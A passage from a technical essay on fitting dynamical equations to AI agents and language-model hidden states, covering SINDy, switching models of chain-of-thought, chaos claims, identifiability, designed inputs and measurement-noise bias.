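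For a language model, the transcript serves as m. The newest token's hidden vector is only part of the state, because the model also draws on earlier tokens' vectors through a mechanism called attention. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026), which fits a straight line to three successive vectors, calls this "perhaps the lossiest summary imaginable" of the context.

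*Chaos in reason* provides experimental evidence. It very slightly altered the numerical encoding of a prompt, limited the model's attention to a window of the most recent tokens, and counted the tokens generated before the altered and original runs first differed. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never differed. With very short windows, they differed almost at once. With intermediate windows, identical new tokens filled the window before any difference appeared, and the runs then stayed identical. When the window was long enough to keep the prompt in view, the runs eventually differed. A change in the prompt thus stopped mattering once it had left the window, as one would expect if the window's contents are the state. The paper concludes that language models resemble delay systems, in which the next step depends on a stretch of the past.

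### Learning the coordinates and the equation together

When nobody knows good coordinates, a computer can search for them. An autoencoder is a neural network in two halves: an encoder compresses the measurements x into a few numbers z, and a decoder rebuilds x from z. An ordinary autoencoder ignores time, so its z may not follow any short equation. The SINDy autoencoder of Champion and colleagues trains the network and fits a sparse equation for z at the same time, by minimizing a weighted sum of four quantities:

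- the error in rebuilding x from z
- the error in the rate of change of x, after the decoder translates the equation's prediction back into the original measurements
- the error in the rate of change of z
- the total size of the equation's coefficients.

The first two prevent a trivial solution in which the encoder maps every measurement to the same number and z' = 0 fits perfectly. Every 500 passes through the data, the program permanently deletes all coefficients below 0.1. At the end, it drops the size penalty that had pulled the coefficients toward zero and trains for another 1,000 passes.

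For their main test, Champion and colleagues buried the three variables of the Lorenz system in 128 measurements, each a mixture of the variables and their cubes. The best of the shortest models was

z₁' = −10.0z₁ − 10.9z₂

z₂' = −0.9z₂ + 9.6z₁z₃

z₃' = −7.1 − 2.7z₃ − 3.1z₁z₂.

Shifting z₃ and rescaling z₂ and z₃ turns this system into the Lorenz system, with 27.7 in place of the true 28 and 2.7 in place of 8/3. Without those changes the two look different, because the Lorenz system has a z₁ term in its second equation and no constant in its third. Unlike Champion and colleagues, a researcher studying an agent would not know which form to aim for.

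They also trained each model ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values of the network:

| System | Measurements per moment | Equations from ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 128 | Two with 7 terms, two with 10, one with 11, five with 15 or more |
| Spiral wave | 10,000 | Three linear oscillations, six nonlinear ones, one with an extra term |
| Video of a pendulum | 2,601 | Five correct, one linear oscillation, four with an extra term |

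All ten models of the Lorenz data left less than 1% of the variance unexplained. The ten-term models had the lowest error, so choosing by accuracy alone would have given an equation with three terms too many. The linear and nonlinear equations for the spiral wave also had similar errors. Their predictions could differ after a push that changed the size of the oscillation, because only a linear oscillation must keep the same period at every size. However, the data came from a single undisturbed run. For the pendulum, by contrast, the five correct models were also the most accurate.

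Another risk of freely learned coordinates is that information about the system moves from the equation into the encoder. For example, if z' = −z again, with z positive, then the coordinate c = −ln z satisfies c' = 1. That equation could equally describe a clock, because everything specific to the system is now in the formula for c. Such a coordinate exists for any smooth system near any point where it is not at rest, so a simple equation in learned coordinates is weak evidence that the system itself is simple. The encoder for the Lorenz data also has about 10,000 parameters, compared with seven terms in the equation, so the full model is far from compact.

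The method also needs nearly noise-free measurements, though less so in discrete time, where it doesn't have to estimate rates of change. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adapts it to noisy data but keeps SINDy's assumption of sparsity. The encoder may also fail on data unlike its training set. In that case, Champion and colleagues suggest keeping the same terms in the equation and retraining the network. For an agent, retraining would also test the equation, because terms that reflect the agent's real dynamics should still fit afterward.

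### Switching models of reasoning

Two studies of language models' activations use a different type of model. Both follow a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps that it writes before answering, and take one hidden vector at the end of each sentence. They then fit a switching linear model, in which the system is always in one of several regimes and each regime s has its own linear rule:

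z(t+1) = A_s z(t) + b_s + noise.

A table of probabilities governs the jumps from one regime to another.

Carson and Reisizadeh collected about 9,800 chains of thought, with about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps, from eight models of 2 to 70 billion parameters. They reduced the vectors to 40 principal components, which captured about half of the variance, and used four regimes. The paper reports a held-out R² (the share of variance the predictions explain) of 0.68 in the main text and 0.74 in a comparison of model variants. A single linear model reached 0.51, or 0.58 when restricted to the same 40 dimensions.

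The fitted rules depended heavily on which language model produced the data. Rules fitted to Llama-2-70B on math problems scored 0.73 on the same model and task, 0.65 when that model answered general questions, and 0.48 when Carson and Reisizadeh applied them to Mistral-7B on the math problems.

Carson and Reisizadeh also studied how inputs move a model between regimes by inserting misleading prompts into the reasoning of Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B. This produced about 3,000 chains of around 50 steps, to which they fitted a switching model with three regimes: factual, transitional and misinformed. The R² was 0.72 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma. The paper's text and table give different figures for the baselines, but all are lower: 0.33 to 0.45 for a linear model and 0.46 to 0.58 for a small recurrent neural network. According to the table, the switching model also correctly predicted whether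 the language model would accept the false claim in 88% of cases for Llama and 85% for Gemma, against 68% and 65% for the recurrent network. The misleading prompts sharply raised the probability of entering the misinformed regime. Because the study intervened on the text but not on the activations, it shows that the regimes track the effect of the prompts but doesn't establish that they cause it.

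Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, studied how training a model to reason changes it internally. They compared four base models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained for reasoning. Instead of principal components, they used a learned encoder that puts neighboring sentences of a solution close together and distant ones far apart. They call the resulting representation low-dimensional but don't report the number of dimensions. They chose the number of regimes using a statistical criterion, and the average number in effective use was 2.6 to 5.3 for the base models and 4.7 to 5.8 for the reasoning models.

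The regimes have some recognizable content. In the smallest reasoning model, a single regime contained 78% of the material that another language model had labeled as managing uncertainty and 68% of the self-checking. The evidence for persistence, the paper's main claim, is more mixed. The probability of staying in the same regime rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in the Llama pair but fell from 0.78 to 0.77 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair. On math problems that both Qwen versions had solved, however, the average unbroken stretch in one regime grew from 2.9 to 8.7 sentences. Harrasse and colleagues also prove that persistence cannot be determined from the data if the fitted model has even one regime too many.

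The regimes add little to prediction. In six comparisons on math problems, they raised R² over a single linear model by 0.06 to 0.12 for base models and by 0.04 to 0.06 for reasoning models. The gain was larger for the base model in every comparison, which fits poorly with the claim that reasoning training gives the regimes a richer organization. Shuffling the sentences made the gains negative, so the regimes depend on the order of the reasoning. In the middle layers, the switching models accounted for 24% to 48% of the variance in reasoning models and 45% to 65% in base models. Some of this may come from information in later sentences, because the algorithm assigns each sentence to a regime after processing the whole chain.

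Harrasse and colleagues report two interventions, one on the fitted model and one on the language model. In the first, they shuffled the regime labels, and the fitted model's predictions got worse. This shows that the fitted regimes differ from each other, but not that the language model uses them. In the second, they edited base models' activations every 20 tokens, pushing them toward the regime that a reasoning model would most likely enter next. The steered models solved 22% to 60% of a set of hard problems at least once in eight attempts.

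The base models scored zero on these problems, but only because Harrasse and colleagues had selected problems that the base model failed eight times out of eight. A problem that a model solves one time in ten has a 43% chance of being selected this way, and the model would then have a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight fresh attempts without steering. A fair baseline needs those fresh attempts, as well as attempts with random pushes of equal strength. The result is still the most direct evidence in either study that fitted dynamics can change what a model does.

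### One formula or several

Neither study produced a sparse equation. Carson and Reisizadeh's model has four regimes, each with a 40-by-40 matrix and 40 constants, for a total of 6,560 coefficients, excluding those that describe the noise. The models are also stochastic, so they predict a distribution of next steps instead of a single step.

Their results count against a single linear equation in these coordinates, but a short nonlinear one remains possible. An example in Carson and Reisizadeh's own appendix shows why:

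x' = bx − ax³ + noise,

with a and b positive. Without noise, x settles at either √(b/a) or −√(b/a). With a little noise, it hovers near one of these points for a long time and occasionally jumps to the other. A switching model would find two regimes, although one formula with two terms generates both. Neither study compared its model with a sparse nonlinear equation, so nobody can say from their results whether one would do as well. The search would be difficult, since a polynomial library in 40 variables has 861 terms even at degree two.

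Other researchers describe trajectories without fitting a rule for the next step. For example, *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies the size, direction and stability of steps in models that reason in hidden vectors instead of written sentences. Such measures may help researchers choose state variables, but they don't produce predictions that can be tested.

### Claims of chaos

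In a chaotic system, two runs that begin almost identically stay within a bounded region, but the distance between them initially grows like e^(λt), where λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent. If language models behave this way, we can't forecast a single run for long, even with a correct equation.

*Chaos in reason* tested one 1.5-billion-parameter model that always chose the most probable token. It compared pairs of runs whose prompt encodings differed by a tiny amount. In about 90% of pairs, the runs at first produced identical tokens, and the distance between their hidden vectors sometimes shrank. Then one token differed and the distance jumped. Because the distance grew in jumps, exponential curves fitted it poorly, and the paper gives no robust value for λ. By intervening on the model, the experiment establishes strong sensitivity to small changes, but without the smooth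 exponential growth that usually indicates chaos.

The paper also estimates that the last layer's trajectories occupy far fewer dimensions than the 1,536 available. The estimate varies with the measure of distance, and the pattern broke down when the model sampled its tokens at random, as chatbots often do. The paper does not fit an equation for how the trajectories change, so it has no predictive score to compare with a baseline.

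*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) also describes language models as chaotic, but it mainly tracks changes from layer to layer inside one 14-billion-parameter model. The hidden vectors grew by a factor of about 1.32 per layer in the first ten layers and 1.08 in the later ones. A Lyapunov exponent instead measures how quickly two runs separate when one rule is applied repeatedly over the long run, whereas this model has only 40 layers, each with its own parameters. The measurements concern how the network computes a single token, so they provide little evidence about an equation for behavior over many turns.

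Even if the agent's dynamics were chaotic, a short equation could still describe them, as with the Lorenz system, which is chaotic but has only seven terms. The jumps that occur when the model picks one token over another are a bigger obstacle, because a smooth equation for the hidden vectors leaves that choice out. A researcher can model the choice as a random switch, or restart the agent many times from the same point and fit an equation to the average response.

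## When the data single out one equation

Suppose every message in the stance example is supportive, so that u = 1 at each turn. The agent still follows z(t+1) = 0.7z(t) + 0.2u(t) + 0.05, but now the equation

z(t+1) = 0.7z(t) + 0.25

fits the log perfectly, however long the log runs. This equation has no input term, so it describes an agent that does not respond to messages at all. When the first critical message arrives (u = −1), its prediction is too high by 0.4.

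The error comes from the data and not from the search. With u always 1, the library's column for u is identical to the column of ones, and the column for zu is identical to the column for z. Four different two-term equations therefore fit the log exactly, and they disagree as soon as the input changes:

| Equation for z(t+1) | Error when u = 1 | Prediction for z = 0.5 and u = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7z + 0.25 | 0 | 0.60 |
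| 0.7z + 0.25u | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.7zu + 0.25 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.7zu + 0.25u | 0 | −0.60 |
| 0.7z + 0.2u + 0.05 (true) | 0 | 0.20 |

A preference for short equations counts against the true rule, which is the longest of the five. A small ridge penalty doesn't help either. It divides each coefficient equally between the identical columns, and the resulting equation predicts a stance of exactly 0 after any critical message.

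An equation is identifiable from a dataset, within a stated class of models, if no other equation in the class fits the data exactly. Changing either the data or the class can change whether an equation is identifiable. If the researcher knew that the constant was 0.05 and that the rule had no zu term, the supportive messages alone would determine the other two coefficients. If the researcher knew only that the rule had no zu term, adding a single critical message to the supportive ones would determine all three.

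Identifiability is a separate question from whether a method works. In *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026) prove that, as measurements become complete and noise-free, their method finds a law that fits. To prove that it finds the true law, they must also assume that the true law is identifiable.

### The moment matrix

For a fixed library, one matrix shows whether the data can tell all the candidate equations apart. Let Φ(x) be the list of values that the library terms take at a visited state x, including the input at that moment. An equation with coefficients ξ predicts ξ·Φ(x), the sum of the terms weighted by their coefficients. If a rival equation has coefficients ξ′, then the average squared difference between the two predictions over N visited states is

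D = (1/N) Σ (v·Φ(xₙ))² = vᵀMv, with v = ξ − ξ′ and M = (1/N) Σ Φ(xₙ)Φ(xₙ)ᵀ.

Each entry of the moment matrix M is the average product of two library terms. The smallest eigenvalue of M is the smallest value of D over all differences v of length 1. If this eigenvalue is zero, some combination of terms vanishes at every visited state, so adding any multiple of it to the true equation leaves every prediction at those states unchanged.

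With the library {1, z, u, zu}, if every message is supportive (u = 1), every row of the log has the form (1, z, 1, z). The combinations 1 − u and z − zu both vanish, so M has two zero eigenvalues. More supportive messages add rows of the same form, so these eigenvalues stay zero however long the log gets. The five-turn log in the earlier worked example mixes supportive and critical messages. The smallest eigenvalue of its M is about 0.01, so those five turns determine all four coefficients.

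Under constant support, the stance settles at 0.83. From then on every row is the same, and M has three zero eigenvalues. The equation z(t+1) = z(t) fits these rows perfectly with a single term, although it describes an agent that would hold any stance forever.

A small positive eigenvalue is a milder problem, because more data can overcome it. Suppose each measurement of the next state has an independent error with variance σ², and let λ be the smallest eigenvalue. An unbiased estimate of the combination of coefficients that the data constrain least then requires at least σ²/(λε²) measurements to have a standard error of at most ε. Halving λ doubles this minimum. Because λ depends on the units of the library terms, its values can be compared only for the same library on the same scale.

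A zero eigenvalue means that no equation from the full library is the unique best fit, but limiting the number of terms sometimes restores uniqueness. Two different equations with at most k terms each differ in at most 2k coefficients, so they give different values somewhere in the data unless a combination of 2k or fewer terms is zero at every data point. In the stance example, 1 − u is such a combination and has only two terms, so even one-term equations can fit the data equally well.

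Measurement noise can hide a zero eigenvalue, because random errors make identical columns look slightly different. *Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok, 2024) presents tests that allow for this. As noise increased, the test for linear equations stopped recognizing non-unique equations first. It still recognized unique ones at noise levels thousands of times higher.

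### One system in eight regimes

Comparisons of equation-discovery methods usually use many different systems, which makes it hard to tell whether a failure is due to a difficult equation or to uninformative data. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, separated the two by keeping the equations and changing only the behavior. They used Lorenz-84, a simplified model of the atmosphere:

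x₀' = −x₁² − x₂² − 0.25x₀ + 0.25F

x₁' = x₀x₁ − 4x₀x₂ − x₁ + 1

x₂' = 4x₀x₁ + x₀x₂ − x₂.

Changing the forcing F changes one constant without adding or removing terms. Depending on F, the system comes to rest at a fixed point, repeats a small or a large loop, or moves chaotically. Gallo and colleagues studied one fixed-point regime, two loops and five degrees of chaos. In each regime they simulated five trajectories and discarded the beginning of each to keep only settled behavior. They then ran SINDy with 20 polynomial terms and PySR with addition, subtraction and multiplication.

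They scored the results with Soft F1, a measure of structural recovery. A correct term with the correct coefficient gets full credit, and the credit falls exponentially as the coefficient's relative error grows. A missing or false term gets about 0.05. The final score combines the average credit over the terms found with the average over the true terms, and equals 1 only for the correct equation. The measure is lenient. A four-term equation that lacks its constant still scores 0.87, even though a missing constant changed the agent's resting point and its speed of recovery in the stance example.

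| Regime | Smallest eigenvalue, 20 terms | Soft F1, true terms mixed with others | Soft F1, true terms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 0 | At most 0.25 | SINDy 0, PySR 0.49 |
| Small loop | 0.00006 | SINDy 0.64, PySR 0.89 | 1.0 |
| Large loop | 0.0016 | At least 0.98 | At least 0.98 |
| Five chaotic regimes | 0.0017 to 0.0050 | At least 0.98 | At least 0.98 |

The fixed-point score never rose above 0.25, even as the data increased from 20 to 10,000 measurements. The large loop and all the chaotic regimes reached 0.99 by about 2,100 measurements. Among these regimes, stronger chaos did not consistently raise the score. Measurement noise lowered the scores in every regime where Gallo and colleagues tested it, and neither the large loop nor the chaotic regimes consistently scored higher under noise.

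At a fixed point, SINDy scored 0 even when its library held only the true terms, because every rate of change is zero there and an equation with no terms fits perfectly. Gallo and colleagues prove more generally that at a fixed point where at least two library terms are nonzero, every equation has a rival that is at least as short and fits equally well. The rows of data are identical, so they give only one number to fit, and a researcher can always replace one term with a rescaled version of another without changing that number.

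The small loop has a small positive eigenvalue, so by the formula above it takes about 25 times as much data as the large loop to reach the same precision. Its data still contain enough information to identify the equations. When Gallo and colleagues removed SINDy's ridge penalty and set the threshold using their knowledge of the true coefficients, SINDy recovered the equations exactly from about 30 measurements. With 2% measurement noise, the same settings scored only 0.60 on 5,000 measurements.

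In another test, SINDy had eight cubic terms to choose from, none of which appears in the true equations. The Soft F1 scores were at most 0.16 in every regime. Yet on two of the five small-loop trajectories, the fitted equations predicted held-out data with an R² of 1.00. The held-out data continued each trajectory around the same loop. Such data test an equation only at states where it already agrees with other candidate equations.

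For example, the force that keeps a planet on a circular orbit of radius R could be gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, or a spring, which pulls harder as the distance grows. If the two forces are equal at distance R, they produce the same orbit, and no measurement on the circle can distinguish them. On an orbit whose distance varies by 1%, the two forces never differ by more than about 3%. The evidence per measurement grows with the square of the variation, so if the distance varies by 2%, each measurement provides about four times as much evidence.

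These experiments used simulated systems without built-in randomness and gave the methods every state variable. Researchers can get a warning with little computation by calculating the smallest eigenvalue before fitting anything. But Gallo and colleagues haven't tested how well this eigenvalue alone predicts recovery.

### Does discovery require chaos?

Gallo and colleagues found that a large loop worked as well as chaos for Lorenz-84. *When Is a System Discoverable from Data?* (Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues, 2025) considers a different class of models, so its subtitle, "Discovery requires chaos", conflicts with that finding less than it seems to.

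*Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Scholl, Bacho and colleagues, 2022) gives the principle that connects them. If a class of functions contains the sum and difference of any two of its members, the data single out one equation if and only if no member other than zero vanishes on all the data. Otherwise, adding the vanishing function to the true equation gives another equation that fits the data equally well. For a finite library, such a function exists exactly when the moment matrix has a zero eigenvalue.

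A system that travels forever around the circle x² + y² = 1 shows how much depends on the class:

| Equations allowed | Does the circle single out one? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in x and y | Yes | No combination ax + by is zero all around the circle |
| Polynomials up to degree two | No | x² + y² − 1 is zero everywhere on the circle |
| All analytic functions | No | They include all polynomials |
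| All continuous functions | No | A function can change anywhere off the circle |

Shumaylov and colleagues study the two largest classes. For continuous functions, they prove that a single trajectory determines the equation only if the system has a trajectory that comes arbitrarily close to every state in the region considered. This property, called topological transitivity, is central to most definitions of chaos. It is necessary because a continuous function can take any shape in a gap the trajectory never enters.

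Analytic functions, which include polynomials, sines and exponentials, are less flexible because their values in a small region determine them everywhere. A trajectory can therefore single out one analytic equation even if it leaves gaps, as long as it does not lie entirely on the zero set of some nonzero analytic function. Chaotic trajectories often meet this condition. In the classical Lorenz system, the trajectory settles onto a set with a fractal dimension of about 2.06 in three-dimensional space, and Shumaylov and colleagues prove that any dimension above 2 is enough in this case. A frictionless pendulum does not meet the condition, because its energy E stays at a constant value c and E − c is therefore zero throughout its motion. Adding multiples of E − c to its equations produces other analytic equations that fit just as well.

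Their own counterexample shows that chaos isn't necessary, even for analytic functions. A damped system that spirals into a point of rest is discoverable from one trajectory if the data include the spiral. They also accept that researchers can discover non-chaotic systems in practice by searching a finite or sparse set of equations, or by using many more trajectories. The subtitle therefore overstates the result. A trajectory has to explore more of the state space when the class contains more equations.

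Even so, chaos helped in most of the systems that Gallo and colleagues simulated. In Lorenz-96, a five-variable system for which they used 56 terms, both loops had zero eigenvalues. At one sample size, SINDy scored about 1.0 on chaotic data but only about 0.10 on the larger loop. In three other systems, it scored about 1.0 on chaos and no more than 0.44 on loops. The large loop of Lorenz-84 shows that chaos is not required, but with a broad library, other repeating patterns may be less informative.

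Scholl and colleagues also work out several simple cases. If a single variable obeys x' = F(x), any non-constant solution determines F among all analytic functions. Equations for acceleration are harder to identify, even when only linear ones are considered. The decay x = e^(−t) satisfies both x'' = x and x'' = −x'. But if x starts at 1 with no initial speed, it grows without limit under x'' = x and stays at 1 under x'' = −x'. An agent that returns smoothly to rest after a single disturbance could produce data of this kind.

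Another of their examples is a solitary water wave that keeps its shape as it travels. It satisfies the Korteweg–de Vries equation, a nonlinear equation for waves in shallow water, but it also satisfies a much simpler equation in which any shape travels at one fixed speed. Sparse regression would select the simpler equation unless the data also included a second wave traveling at a different speed, which that equation can't fit.

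### When sparse systems are harder to identify

SINDy assumes that equations are short. Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025) show in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* that short equations can be harder to identify than long ones, even though they have fewer unknowns. They study systems dx/dt = Ax, where the matrix A lists how strongly each variable influences itself and the others. Earlier work had established that one noiseless trajectory is enough to identify almost every such system if all the entries of A are free to vary. That result does not hold when many entries are exactly zero.

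Data from one run can't single out an equation when two variables are influenced by nothing, including themselves, because both then stay constant. Suppose x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4 throughout a run, and a third variable obeys x₃' = 0.4x₁. The equation x₃' = 0.2x₂ fits equally well and is equally short. Other starting values would change the ratio between x₁ and x₂, but the ratio is fixed within any one run, so there is always another equation that fits equally well. A second run with a different ratio distinguishes the two equations. If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the first gives a rate of 0.8 and the second gives 0.2.

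Casolo and colleagues calculate how often this must happen if each entry of A is zero with probability p, independently of the others. With n variables, the chance that a given variable receives no influence is pⁿ. The chance that at least two variables receive none is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ⁿ − npⁿ(1 − pⁿ)ⁿ⁻¹.

This is a lower bound on the probability that no single trajectory can identify the system, whatever its starting point. With five variables and p = 0.8, each variable receives one influence on average, p⁵ is 0.328, and the bound is 53%. If p is 0.5 instead, the bound falls to 0.9%. Large systems have a sharp threshold at p = 1 − ln(n)/n, or an average of ln(n) influences per variable, which is about 3.9 for 50 variables. As n grows, nearly all systems clearly sparser than this are unidentifiable from one trajectory.

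Casolo and colleagues tested whether practical methods avoid the problem by fitting SINDy and a neural-network model to simulated trajectories and keeping only the fits that reproduced the data well. The share of influences that these fits got wrong generally rose with sparsity. The theory covers only linear systems without noise or inputs. Real networks also don't have zeros scattered independently, but Casolo and colleagues prove a positive lower bound for more general patterns of zeros as well.

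Adding inputs may not be enough to single out one equation. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) finds that inputs to sparse systems often cannot reach every part of the state. When they cannot, even a richly varied input leaves some of the equation undetermined, unless the starting state sets the unreachable parts in motion.

Many of an AI agent's variables stay constant during a run. For example, the tone of a language model's system prompt and the limit it sets on reply length do not change within a conversation. If the replies are unusually cautious, a researcher cannot tell from that conversation which is responsible. Comparing conversations helps only if the two settings vary independently.

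### Agents that stay in a narrow range

Training tends to make an agent's logs less informative. A controller trained to keep a vehicle in the middle of its lane spends nearly all its time near the middle. Suppose it steers by u = −0.3x, where x is the distance from the middle, and x never exceeds 0.1. The rule u = −0.3x + 0.05x³ differs from the true one by at most 0.00005 in that range. At x = 2, after a gust of wind, the true rule steers back with a strength of 0.6 and the other with only 0.2. The log contains almost no evidence to distinguish the two rules, although the gust is probably the case that matters most.

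Shumaylov and colleagues describe the same conflict in engineering, where the systems whose equations are easiest to discover from data are often the least desirable to operate. Engineers and people who train controllers want stable, predictable behavior, so a good log of normal operation resembles the fixed-point or small-loop data on which SINDy did worst.

Conversations can also settle to a steady state. The drift equation that Dongre and colleagues fitted, D(k+1) − D(k) = a + b × D(k), had an equilibrium of 20.4 for one model. If D always stayed exactly there, every pair of coefficients with a = −20.4b would fit, though these pairs make very different predictions about how long an unusual message would affect the model. With b = −0.1, the conversation would take about seven turns to lose half of a disturbance, and with b = −0.9 it would lose nine-tenths in one turn.

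In real conversations D fluctuates, because the model samples its words at random. This process noise helps identify the equation, since each fluctuation carries over into the next turn and shows how fast the system returns to equilibrium. Measurement noise doesn't help, because it changes the recorded values without affecting the system. But process noise moves the system only through states near equilibrium, and it doesn't vary an input that someone else holds constant.

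### Inputs that depend on the agent

When an agent's inputs respond to its own behavior, the data come from a closed loop. The inputs may then vary a great deal and still reveal nothing about their effect. Suppose the agent in the stance example talks to a partner who pushes back against whatever stance it takes, with u(t) = −0.5z(t). Substituting this into the true rule gives

z(t+1) = 0.6z(t) + 0.05.

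Any equation z(t+1) = az(t) + bu(t) + 0.05 fits the log as long as a − 0.5b = 0.6. The true values, a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, satisfy this condition. So do a = 0.6 and b = 0, where messages have no effect, and a = 0.5 and b = −0.2, where support makes the agent more opposed, so the log does not determine the sign of b. Randomness in the agent's replies would not resolve this, because the partner's messages would follow every fluctuation.

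Brunton and colleagues warned about this situation, so they recommended disturbing the input. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics for model predictive control* (2017) uses the same remedy for the same problem when the fitted equation is meant to steer the system.

The larger the random part of the partner's input, the more precise the estimate of b. Suppose the partner sends u(t) = −0.5z(t) + e(t), where e is random, independent of the stance, and has standard deviation s. If the agent's stance varies randomly by σ from turn to turn, the standard error of b after N turns is about σ/(s√N). With σ = 0.1 and 100 turns, s = 0.1 gives a standard error of 0.1, half the true coefficient, while s = 0.5 gives 0.02. Only the part of the input that doesn't follow from the state helps to estimate b, however much the input varies overall.

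The same ambiguity affects equations for an agent's environment. If a trained controller always chooses its action from what it observes, researchers cannot use its logs to separate the effect of the action from what the environment would have done anyway. In debates between language models, such as those Ko and Geiping ran, the partner's replies depend on the agent's earlier replies. To identify an equation for one model, researchers need messages that vary independently of that model, such as messages they write in advance and assign at random.

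### What designed inputs can repair

A researcher who studies people, the climate or a planet often has to accept the data that the system happens to produce. With an AI agent, the researcher can usually choose both the starting state and the input. In the stance example, it takes only four one-turn experiments to test all combinations of a fully opposed or fully favorable agent with a critical or supportive message:

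| 1 | z | u | zu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In the designed experiment, the average product of any two different columns is zero. The smallest eigenvalue of the moment matrix is 1, about 100 times its value for the five-turn log. The designed experiment therefore needs roughly a hundredth as many turns to reach the same precision on the combination of coefficients that is hardest to estimate.

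Resetting an agent also lets researchers record transients, the behavior before it settles, which they often discard. Gallo and colleagues tested the value of transients on a simulated system that settles onto a circle. Their library had ten terms, but only seven were independent on the circle, so 600 measurements there could not determine the equations. When they replaced half of the measurements with early ones from runs that started at various distances from the center, both SINDy and PySR recovered the equations exactly.

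Transients help only if they vary the combinations of terms that stay fixed in settled data. In the stance example, starting from many different stances but always sending support would keep 1 − u at zero. Adding a few transient measurements never removes information, but they make up a shrinking share of the moment matrix as the log of settled behavior grows. For a fixed budget, many short runs from varied starting points are therefore usually better than one long run.

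Restarting also resolves the ambiguity that Casolo and colleagues found in sparse linear systems. For any two different linear systems, some starting state makes them behave differently, so a researcher who can choose enough starting states can always identify the system. With a language model, the researcher writes different transcripts, including replies the model never gave, and records how it continues each one. Sending several different messages after the same transcript breaks the closed loop, because the messages no longer depend on what the model has said.

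Cipresso argues that the variety of the experimenter's interventions determines which parts of a person's dynamics an experiment can reveal. Combining repeated trials on a person requires assuming that the person hasn't changed between them. A language model with fixed parameters and no stored memory returns to exactly the same state when restarted from the same transcript. This advantage disappears if the product keeps notes between conversations or the provider updates the model during the study.

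Even well-designed inputs cannot always single out one equation. If two library terms are equal by definition, no experiment can tell them apart. If the true rule contains a term that is missing from the library, good excitation determines only the best substitute the library can provide. Any part of the state that the researcher can neither set nor influence may also stay undetermined.

Extreme states may also trigger behavior that doesn't occur in ordinary conversations, because the transcript attributes statements to the model that it would never make. The four experiments in the table use only the two ends of the stance scale. They would determine a straight-line rule very precisely, but could not show whether the response is a straight line in between, because z² is 1 in every row, just like the constant. Detecting a curve requires experiments at intermediate stances as well.

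## How noise distorts the recovered equation

Even with well-chosen inputs, the recorded numbers contain errors and the agent behaves partly at random. Let x be the distance between the agent's stance and its resting stance in the running example, with neutral messages throughout, and let y be the value in the log:

x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + w(t)

y(t) = x(t) + e(t).

The term e is measurement noise, such as the error of a second language model that rates each reply for stance. It changes the logged data but doesn't affect the agent's behavior. The term w is process noise. For example, if the agent happens to sample an unusually supportive sentence, that sentence enters the transcript and influences later replies. *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling* makes the same distinction for people. A good night's sleep can raise someone's concentration for several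 hours, but pressing the wrong button affects only one measurement.

Different users, standing instructions or stored notes may also give each run its own resting stance, which stays fixed until the run ends.

If an agent can be restarted, a researcher can estimate the size of each source of variation. Rating the same reply many times shows the measurement noise. Generating the next reply many times from the same transcript and rating each version shows the measurement and process noise combined. Comparing the levels at which whole runs settle shows the lasting differences between runs.

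### Errors in rates of change

In continuous time, the simplest estimate of the rate of change is the forward difference, (y(t+h) − y(t))/h. Suppose each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, and h is 0.1. The numerator contains two such errors, so its error has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.01, or about 0.014. Dividing by h increases the standard deviation to about 0.14.

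Measuring more often increases the error that noise causes in the estimated derivative. At a step of 0.01, this error is 1.4. A longer step h reduces it, but the forward difference treats the curve between two measurements as a straight line, which adds an error of about h/2 times the second derivative. If the second derivative is 1, the two errors are equal at a step of about 0.17, where each is about 0.08.

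*Debiasing Continuous-time Nonlinear Autoregressions* (2025) explains that the random movement from process noise over a step shrinks in proportion to √h, where h is the step length, whereas a measurement error stays the same size. Shortening the steps therefore doesn't remove the bias from measurement noise, and the estimation method has to cancel it.

### Coefficients that shrink

Fitting a model to agents that act in turns requires no derivatives, but measurement noise still distorts the recovered equation. *A Priori Denoising Strategies for Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2022) points out that SINDy has noise on both sides of the regression, in the target and in the library columns. Noise in the target only adds scatter, while noise in a library column biases the coefficient.

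Suppose x has a variance of 0.04 and the rating errors have a variance of 0.01, independent of x and of each other. Least squares divides the covariance of y(t+1) and y(t) by the variance of y(t):

(0.7 × 0.04) / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.56.

More data will not help, because the estimate converges to 0.56 instead of the true 0.7. The agent loses half of a disturbance in about 1.9 steps, but the fitted equation gives about 1.2, so disturbances seem to fade faster than they do.

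The noise can also create a false term. If the library includes the previous rating, a long log gives

y(t+1) = 0.50y(t) + 0.11y(t−1).

A researcher might take the second term as evidence of hidden memory, since a missing state variable has the same effect. Noise also distorts nonlinear columns. On average, (x + e)³ equals x³ + 0.03x, so a noisy cubic column partly substitutes for the linear one. Choosing the right terms therefore does not guarantee accurate coefficients, as *Simultaneous Identification and Denoising of Dynamical Systems* (2022) notes.

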